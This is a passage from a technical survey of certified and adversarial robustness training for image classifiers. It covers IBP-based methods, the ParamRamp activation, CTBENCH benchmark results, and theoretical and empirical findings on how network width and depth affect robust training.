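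In the longer schedule, batch normalisation accounted for 2.4 of the 3.9 points gained, and nearly all of that came from normalising the one fully connected hidden layer that earlier networks had left unnormalised. The new initialisation made the result slightly worse on its own but improved it by 0.8 points when used with both penalties.

Batch normalisation also guards against training that satisfies the width penalty by shrinking the network's output. Shi and colleagues warn that without it, training can narrow the intervals this way, which would bring the network closer to a constant classifier.

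The initialisation and the penalties made no significant difference when applied to CROWN-IBP, although batch normalisation still helped. CROWN-IBP already has tighter bounds and more active units, so the initialisation and penalties had less to correct.

All the averages in the table are well below the 90% verified error of a constant output, including the one for plain IBP with 20 epochs of growing radius. The ablation therefore shows that these changes improve training, but not that they rescue a run that would otherwise collapse. The MNIST results at a radius of 0.4 give some evidence that the changes also make training more stable. The ResNeXt's verified error fell from 15.36% to 13.43%, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 0.94 to 0.17 points. On CIFAR-10, the same architecture's results did not vary less between runs.

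The best run on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 reached a verified error of 65.03% in 160 epochs. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, the method reached 82.36% in 80 epochs, compared with 84.14% for the best earlier network after 800 epochs. Shi and colleagues estimate that the CIFAR-10 training takes 2.6 hours on one GPU, about a twentieth of the time needed for the 2,000-epoch version of CROWN-IBP.

These results were the state of the art for conventional networks in 2021, but only narrowly on CIFAR-10, and the clear advance was in speed. A network combining CROWN-IBP with a new activation function had reached a CIFAR-10 error of 65.08% after 3,200 epochs, lower than the 65.58% average of Shi and colleagues' five runs. A different architecture, built from units that compute distances, reached 64.90%.

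### An activation with two flat regions

The new activation function was ParamRamp, from Lyu and colleagues. They left the pressure towards insensitive units in place and changed what an insensitive unit can output. A ReLU is flat only where its output is zero. ParamRamp is also flat, or nearly so, above a bending point r:

$$f(z)=\begin{cases}\eta z & z<0\\ z & 0\le z\le r\\ r+\eta(z-r) & z>r\end{cases}$$

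Each unit learns its own r. The slope η is zero or a small number such as 0.01.

With η = 0, a unit whose input interval lies entirely above r outputs exactly r, however the attacker changes the image. If the interval for z lies above r for one class and below zero for another, the unit's output distinguishes the two classes, and its output interval has zero width for both. A ReLU unit can also distinguish them, but its output interval for the first class has positive width, which loosens the bounds in later layers.

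In an IBP-trained network with ParamRamp, most units ended up in one of the two flat regions. Many were still in the lower one, but a considerable share were in the upper one. The table gives the verified error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in percent, computed with intervals.

| Activation | IBP training | CROWN-IBP training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 70.81 | 66.94 |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.01 | 69.05 | 68.54 |
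| Leaky ReLU, slope falling from 0.01 to 0 | 68.32 | 72.28 |
| ParamRamp, η = 0 | 68.89 | 65.24 |
| ParamRamp, η = 0.01 | 68.26 | 66.04 |
| ParamRamp, η falling from 0.01 to 0 | 67.26 | 65.19 |

Leaky ReLU lets gradients through inactive units but adds no second flat region. It did better than ReLU in IBP training but worse in CROWN-IBP training, while ParamRamp did better than ReLU in both, whichever slope it used. A gradient through inactive units is therefore not enough to explain ParamRamp's advantage.

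On MNIST at a radius of 0.4, ParamRamp reduced the verified error more for IBP (from 14.80% to 10.90%) than for CROWN-IBP (from 12.06% to 10.68%). It therefore gave IBP most of the benefit of tighter early bounds without using linear bounds, though it increased IBP's training time by 9%.

Lyu and colleagues checked whether the extra parameters alone could explain the improvement by comparing their network with larger ReLU networks from earlier work. The best of those had a verified error of 66.62% on CIFAR-10, compared with 65.19% for their network. They took the ReLU results from the original papers instead of repeating the runs, so small differences in the table may not mean much. ParamRamp needs a carefully chosen starting value for r, and it overfitted in some settings.

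### Smaller boxes and blended losses

All the methods described so far train on a true upper bound of the worst-case loss. Newer methods train on an estimate that may be too low, then use a slower, more precise verifier after training to prove which images are safe. The guarantee comes from the verifier, so the training loss does not have to be a bound.

An early result suggested that adding a PGD loss to interval bound training could help. Gowal and colleagues needed this loss to reach their best verified error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which was 68.44%. The error without it was 73.52%, according to Zhang and colleagues, who asked Gowal's group for the figure.

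SABR, one of the main methods of this kind that Mao and colleagues describe, first runs a PGD attack to find an adversarial input, then propagates intervals only from a small box around it. The box's radius is a fraction of the full training radius ε. For MNIST at a test radius of 0.1, the best settings were a training radius of 0.2 and a fraction of 0.4, which give the small box a radius of 0.08. Its input intervals are 2.5 times narrower than those of the full box, and fewer units become unstable and are pushed to switch off.

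TAPS keeps the full box and switches from intervals to a PGD attack partway through the network. Intervals overestimate the worst-case loss and the attack underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. STAPS makes the same switch but starts from SABR's small box.

Expressive losses, introduced by De Palma and colleagues in 2024, can be adjusted to any point between the PGD loss and the interval loss. One of them, MTL-IBP, is a weighted average of the two. The useful weight on the interval loss differs greatly with the radius. Mao and colleagues searched between 0.01 and 0.05 for the small radii and between 0.4 and 0.6 for the large ones. At a small radius, the interval loss only slightly modifies adversarial training, while at a large one it makes up about half of the total and much of its pressure on the units remains.

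### Current results and practice

Papers on certified training have often compared a carefully tuned new method with old published figures. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues instead tuned every method and used the same seven-layer network and verifier for all of them. The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
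|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| TAPS | 74.44 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 28.64 / 21.58 |
| STAPS | 77.05 / 64.21 | 51.49 / 35.11 | 30.63 / 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |

At the two small radii, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is about 8 percentage points higher than IBP's. At 8/255 the difference is only 0.13 points, although MTL-IBP is nearly 6 points more accurate on unchanged images. Shi and colleagues' best run in 2021 reached a certified accuracy of 34.97% at this radius, so new loss functions added less than half a point over the next four years. On TinyImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 17.64% to 27.73% over the same period.

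Tuning accounts for much of the apparent progress. For IBP on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the published certified accuracy was 93.10%. In CTBENCH, the same settings gave 93.18% and better settings gave 93.80%. TAPS's advantage over IBP, measured as the relative reduction in verified error, shrank from about 8% in the published figures to 2.5%.

Certification still requires giving up much clean accuracy. At 8/255, a PGD-trained network of the same architecture correctly classified 78.71% of unchanged CIFAR-10 images and 35.93% under attack. The verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

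The older remedies remain standard, and every IBP-based method in CTBENCH uses all three changes from Shi and colleagues. The warm-up, during which the radius grows, lasts 20 of 70 epochs on MNIST, 80 of 160 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, and 120 of 240 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It can still take half the run, but it is far shorter than 900 epochs.

Gowal and colleagues' method of mixing in the ordinary loss is also still used. Mao and colleagues gave the ordinary loss a weight of up to 30%, which considerably improved both clean and certified accuracy at small radii. They also found and corrected a fault in several published implementations, which updated the batch normalisation statistics more than once per training step and so interfered with the mixed loss.

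The newer losses allow more unstable units than IBP, but they do not consistently leave more units active. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, interval bounds give an unstable share of at most 2.82% after SABR training and 3.42% after MTL-IBP, compared with 1.26% after IBP. Random sampling gives lower bounds of 1.37% for SABR and 1.53% for MTL-IBP. The intervals are therefore less exact for the newer methods than for IBP, and proving robustness requires a verifier that can examine the two states of an unstable unit separately.

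Mao and colleagues suggest another kind of schedule, which might improve training by starting with easier images. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, all six certified methods failed on the same 452 of 10,000 test images. If the methods had failed independently, they would have had almost no failures in common, so some images seem to be harder for every method.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) computes interval bounds with the same layer-by-layer rule as Gowal and colleagues. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) covers multi-objective tuning in its background. Such tuning suits certified training because a setting that raises clean accuracy can lower certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues found that relaxing the interval loss in SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 improved both accuracies at first, but beyond a certain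 point clean accuracy kept rising while certified accuracy fell sharply.

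## How much width and depth robust training needs

The smallest MNIST network (w = 1) can represent a robust classifier, but networks in this family reliably learn one from scratch only when w is at least 4. Theorists have asked how large a network must be to fit data robustly, and how large it must be for gradient descent to find such a fit. Their answers to the two questions differ by many orders of magnitude.

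### Fitting data robustly takes more capacity

*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) compares the capacity needed to label n training points correctly with the capacity needed to label a whole ball around each point correctly. It measures capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of functions can label in every possible way. A VC dimension of order n log n is enough for ordinary fitting, but robust fitting requires at least order nd, where d is the number of input coordinates (784 for MNIST).

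The factor d comes from balls that almost touch. If d points lie close to where two balls nearly meet, each displaced slightly along a different coordinate axis, then tilting the pair of balls can put any chosen subset of the points in one ball and the rest in the other. A family of functions that can fit every such pair robustly can therefore label the d points in every possible way. n balls form n/2 pairs, which gives nd/2 points in total.

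The requirement is lower at a smaller radius. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) state it in terms of ρ, the radius divided by half the distance between the closest points of different classes. For perturbations limited by straight-line distance, they construct a dataset for which the first hidden layer needs at least ρ² min(n − 1, d) units. A first layer with fewer than d units does not respond to changes in some input directions. If one of these directions leads from one class's region into another's, the network must give the same answer in both.

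For an ℓ∞ attack, robust fitting requires min(n − 1, d) units once ρ exceeds ½, or 784 units for images of MNIST's size. Even the smallest MNIST network has more than that, because each of its two filters produces an output at 784 positions, so the bound does not explain its collapse. When ρ is below 1/(5n√d), which is roughly 10⁻⁷ for MNIST's 60,000 training images, robust fitting takes about as many parameters as ordinary fitting.

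Extra depth cannot always replace missing width. Ordinary fitting needs only a constant width if the network is deep enough, but Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, prove that some datasets defeat every network of width k < d, however deep, when

$$\rho>4832\,n^{-2/k}$$

At a fixed ρ, the width must therefore grow at least with the logarithm of n, the number of training points. The constant is so large that for 60,000 points the theorem rules out only widths 1 and 2. For widths slightly above the input dimension d, Egosi and colleagues construct a network that works at every feasible radius, but its depth is of order nd. For MNIST that is about 47 million layers before constant factors, which is too many to train.

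### Convergence of PGD training in very wide networks

Gao and colleagues also proved that adversarial training converges in a network with H hidden layers of width m, whose weights a projection keeps within a small ball around their starting values. Each layer's weights can move by at most R/√m in total. The theorem requires a width of at least

$$m\;\ge\; C\max\!\Big(\frac{R^9H^{16}}{\eta^7},\;d^2\Big)$$

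where C stands for constant factors. With high probability, the loss under the training attack then comes within η of the lowest worst-case loss that any weights in the ball can achieve.

The proof uses the fact that a very wide network can change its output substantially while each weight hardly moves. When the weights move so little, the output is almost linear in them, which makes the loss almost convex. Results from online learning then apply even though the attack changes as the network does, because they allow an opponent to choose a new loss at every step.

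The guarantee is relative to the best weights in the ball, so a constant classifier satisfies the theorem if none of those weights does better than a constant output. For networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, Gao and colleagues prove that training without a projection makes the loss itself small. They assume that an infinitely wide network can represent a robust classifier near its starting weights. In the case where they calculate the required width explicitly, it grows exponentially with d.

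Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, remove this exponential dependence on d for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They scale the inputs to length 1 and assume that any two training points, even of the same class, are at least a distance s apart. For an attack with a straight-line radius r, the margin is

$$\gamma=s(s-2r)$$

and the sufficient width is a polynomial in d and (n/η)^(1/γ). With s = 1.22, typical of random points in their setting, and r = 0.05, the exponent 1/γ is only 0.73. If the closest points are 0.3 apart, it is about 17. For 50,000 examples and η = 0.1, the term (n/η)^(1/γ) is then about 10⁹⁵. The exponent grows without limit as the radius approaches s/2.

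To prove that a robust solution exists, Zhang and colleagues construct a function with a separate bump around each training point. Each bump is close to the correct label wherever the attacker can move its point, and close to zero around the other points. They then show that a wide network can approximate this function without its weights moving far from their starting values. A narrow network has too few units to memorise examples this way and must rely on features that many examples share.

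Staying near the starting weights can prevent robustness at more moderate widths. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) proves that if a network is wide but not excessively so, and its weights have stayed close to their starting values, one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example. This holds even if the network was adversarially trained. For a network of practical width to become robust, its weights therefore probably have to move much further than the convergence theorems allow. The weights had not yet moved that far in the networks that Liu and colleagues observed on the early plateau.

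### A limit on the radius in IBP training

For certified training, *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) proves convergence only below a certain perturbation radius. The proof covers two-class data and a ReLU network with one hidden layer of m units, and only that layer is trained, by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It also assumes that no two training inputs point in the same direction, even after perturbation.

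If the radius ε is small enough, training certifies every training example with probability at least 1 − δ. The last steps of the proof require a width of

$$\sqrt m\;\ge\;\frac{C_1\,d^{1.5}n^4}{\delta^2\lambda^2-C_2\,\epsilon\, d^{2.5}n^4}$$

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The number λ measures how independently training can adjust the bounds of different examples, and it is close to zero if two examples respond to the weights in nearly the same way. The published theorem has a plus sign in the denominator, but the proof gives a minus sign, which also fits the paper's statement that a larger radius needs a wider network. As the radius grows, the denominator falls to zero, and beyond that point the proof does not guarantee convergence at any width.

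Extra width stops helping because it has two opposing effects. The proof covers a training time proportional to √m, so a wider network has longer to reduce its loss. But the initial interval loss contains a term proportional to ε√m, and a higher loss takes longer to reduce. Above the limit on the radius, the time needed grows with width at least as fast as the time available.

With d = 784 pixels and n ≈ 11,000 training images, d^2.5·n⁴ is more than 10²³, so the theorem covers only perturbation radii far below 1/255, the size of one step in pixel brightness.

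Wang and colleagues also trained such networks to distinguish the MNIST digits 2 and 5, with the radius fixed from the start. At a radius of 0.04, the training error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 hidden units. At larger radii, networks with 2,000 and 5,000 units ended with errors near 50%, the error a constant output would give. This is direct evidence that certified training can collapse in very wide networks. However, Gowal and colleagues trained convolutional networks on all ten digits at a radius of 0.4 by raising the radius gradually, so the collapse does not show that the radius is too large for every network.

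### Why these theorems do not locate the collapse

The convergence theorems give widths sufficient for training to succeed, but much smaller widths may also be enough. In Gao and colleagues' theorem for deep networks, the d² term in the width requirement is alone about 615,000 for MNIST. Ye and colleagues' w = 4 network, which learned from scratch, has only 256 units in its fully connected hidden layer.

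The lower bounds on size show only that a network below a certain width fails on some dataset, often one constructed for the proof, and MNIST may be easier than that dataset. They also don't account for the optimiser and the starting weights, which determined whether the w = 1 network escaped collapse.

The dependence on depth also comes partly from the proof method. Because of the factor H¹⁶, doubling the depth multiplies the sufficient width by up to 65,536. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that width is the only feature of the architecture that their analysis uses, so more depth "can only hurt the bound". Predicting where a particular network collapses requires experiments on that network and dataset.

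### Width and depth in networks trained with IBP

Experiments on certified training show that width and depth have clearly different effects. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) explains the difference through tightness, which is the size of the smallest interval containing every possible output divided by the size of the interval that interval bound propagation (IBP) computes. A tightness of 1 means IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means its intervals are far too large.

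Without ReLUs, two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ produce an output interval whose true half-width is |W₂W₁| times that of the input, but IBP computes it as |W₂||W₁| times. Suppose one input feeds two units with weights of 1, and the output is twice the first unit minus the second. The output then equals the input, but IBP adds the absolute contributions 2 and 1 and returns an interval three times too wide, so the tightness is 1/3. For a ReLU network, Mao and colleagues apply the same calculation to the units that are active at a given image. In a small MNIST network, the result differed from the exact tightness by at most 0.5% at radii up to the training radius of 0.05.

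Wide layers start with loose bounds. In two linear layers with random weights and m units between them, the tightness is approximately

$$\tau\approx\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2m}}$$

The true effect of an input on an output is a sum of m terms with random signs, which largely cancel, so it grows only as √m. IBP adds their absolute values, and this sum grows in proportion to m. Tightness, the ratio of the true effect to the IBP sum, is 0.056 with 500 units, and four times as many units would halve it. Tightness falls exponentially with the number of layers, so depth reduces it more than width does. With six such layers, it is at most 0.056³, or about 0.0002.

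Scaling all the weights changes both interval widths by the same factor, so tightness stays the same. The initialisation of Shi and colleagues therefore stops intervals from growing across layers but does not improve their tightness.

Training on interval bounds raises the tightness, sometimes almost to 1. The table shows results for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at two radii. The last two columns give clean and certified accuracy, in percent.

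| Training method | Tightness, 2/255 | Tightness, 8/255 | Accuracy, 2/255 | Accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.803 | 0.977 | 63.0 / 51.3 | 42.2 / 31.0 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 0.950 | 75.6 / 57.7 | 48.2 / 31.2 |
| PGD | 0.001 | 0.007 | 81.2 / – | 69.3 / – |

Tight bounds require restrictions on the weights. For IBP to be exact in two linear layers, all paths from a given input to a given output must contribute with the same sign. In a network with ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, only 19 of the 100 signs in the overall weight matrix can then be chosen freely. This restriction reduces accuracy, and at 2/255 the looser SABR network beats the IBP network on both measures.

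The restriction seems to hurt wider networks less. When Mao and colleagues widened a 7-layer network from half to 16 times the standard width, the share of training images that IBP could certify rose by less and less, while the tightness gradually fell. When they varied the depth from 3 to 13 layers at a radius of 2/255, the certified share peaked at 7 layers. In deeper networks the tightness rose again, which suggests that training had to restrict the weights more strongly to make the bounds usable.

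The gains on test images were small. The table gives certified accuracy in percent at the standard width and at four times that width for MNIST or twice that width for the other datasets.

| Dataset and radius | IBP, standard | IBP, wider | SABR, standard | SABR, wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.10 | 98.23 | 98.20 | 98.32 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.26 | 93.35 | 93.38 | 93.85 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.85 | 56.18 | 62.84 | 63.28 |
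| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.17 | 33.98 | 34.12 | 34.95 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 19.46 | 19.92 | 21.21 | 21.36 |

Mao and colleagues write that extra width improved certified accuracy in every setting, but their numbers include one exception, IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. None of these networks collapsed, so the results only show how width affects final accuracy.

A further theorem suggests why narrow layers are a problem even after training. Suppose the data vary in only k of d directions, and a linear layer of k units compresses each input before the next layer restores it. The points are recovered exactly, but the intervals around them widen. If the k directions are random and d is large, the intervals grow by a factor of about 2k/π under IBP. For k = 100, this factor is 64, and even the tightest possible intervals grow about 8-fold. A layer with d units could copy the input without widening the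 intervals.

Greater width therefore makes interval bounds looser at the start of training, but it can improve the final network if training survives the early phase. Increasing the perturbation radius gradually helps with this phase.

### Where extra capacity helps under PGD

Extra capacity can reduce robustness in networks that already train successfully against PGD. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, studied a 34-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. Its three stages each have five residual blocks and ten times the basic width.

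In one study, researchers trained networks with every combination of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each of three stages, 125 networks in all. Some networks with more than 80 million parameters were less robust than some with 20 million. The best network had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and 22 million parameters, and it classified 54.03% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack. The standard network, with 46 million parameters, reached 51.43% and ranked 45th.

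Narrowing only the last stage had a similar effect, as the next table shows.

| Width factor of the last stage | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.16 | 87.13 | 52.04 |
| 8 | 33.80 | 87.17 | 52.62 |
| 6 | 24.10 | 86.80 | 53.57 |
| 4 | 17.05 | 87.03 | 54.28 |
| 2 | 12.66 | 86.79 | 53.95 |

The standard network's robust accuracy differs by 0.6 points between the two experiments, so small differences in the table mean little. Narrowing the last stage to a factor of 4 gives an improvement of about 2 points, which is larger than that gap.

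Removing the last stage altogether lowered robust accuracy by about 2 points, and removing blocks from either of the first two stages consistently reduced it. Huang and colleagues suggest that the early layers need capacity to learn from attacked images, while extra capacity near the output makes the logits more sensitive to perturbations. They found that this sensitivity fell when they narrowed the last stage. Narrowing the first stage made that stage less sensitive, but not the whole network.

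With the better proportions, widening every stage still helped a little. Robust accuracy was 50.90% with 1.07 million parameters, 54.99% with 17 million and 55.35% with 68 million. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, a network with these proportions still beat a standard network of similar size, but by a smaller margin (50.03% against 49.18%, each at its best checkpoint).

Comparisons between widths also depend on how much weight the training loss gives to robustness. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) report that when this weight is held fixed, wider networks are more accurate on unchanged images, but attacks change their predictions more often. They recommend increasing the weight with width. A comparison that reuses a weight tuned on a small network can therefore underestimate how robust a larger one could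 be.

These experiments do not include networks as small as those that collapse. Even the smallest network in Huang and colleagues' scaling experiment has about 25 times as many parameters as the narrowest ResNet that Ye and colleagues trained successfully. The finding that smaller networks can be more robust comes from networks with tens of millions of parameters, and it gives no reason to expect the same at a few thousand.

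### Recent scaling results

Recent studies of larger models mostly measure final robustness or the computation needed to achieve it. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed public data on text classifiers built from Pythia, a family of language models in many sizes. The computation needed to reduce an attack's success rate below 10% grew as the 0.60 power of the number of parameters (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times larger would therefore need about four times as much computation for adversarial training, a smaller increase than for pretraining. The training recipe varied with model size, which could affect the exponent. The data cover how much training a model needs to reach a target, so they do not show whether small models collapse.

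*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares existing vision models. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a 13-point drop in the average attack success rate, but the models also differ in their training. The tests, which include random perturbations, masks and common image corruptions, do not measure what happens when a network trains against PGD, so they provide little evidence about collapse.

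For current image datasets, the amount of data may limit robust accuracy more than network size does. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) used networks whose output can never change by more than their input does, in Euclidean distance. After 3,000 epochs, one such network classified almost all CIFAR-10 training images correctly, with a guarantee that no perturbation within a radius of 1 would change the prediction, but it did much worse on test images. Doubling the training data raised certified test accuracy by about 5 points, even with total computation unchanged. Prach and Lampert conclude that capacity is not the current bottleneck, although larger datasets may need larger networks. Their networks could fit the training data, which a collapsed network fails to do.

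### Three separate effects of size

Extra width never reduces what a network can represent, because the added units can have zero weights. Too little width can make robust fitting impossible, but the pruned MNIST networks show that w = 1 is enough for that dataset at a radius of 0.3.

Width and depth also affect how easily training starts. Under PGD, the MNIST networks began to learn reliably between w = 2 and w = 4, and a wider layer is less likely to lose all its units. A deeper network without skip connections has more layers that can die. But even a very wide network can fail to start if the radius is large, as happened in the MNIST experiments with interval bounds.

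The tightness of the bounds matters only for certified training. More width, and especially more depth, loosens the bounds at initialisation, and training must then restrict the weights to tighten them. Extra width can help a network escape collapse under PGD, but under IBP it also raises the initial loss, and a wide network still needs a gradual increase in the radius.
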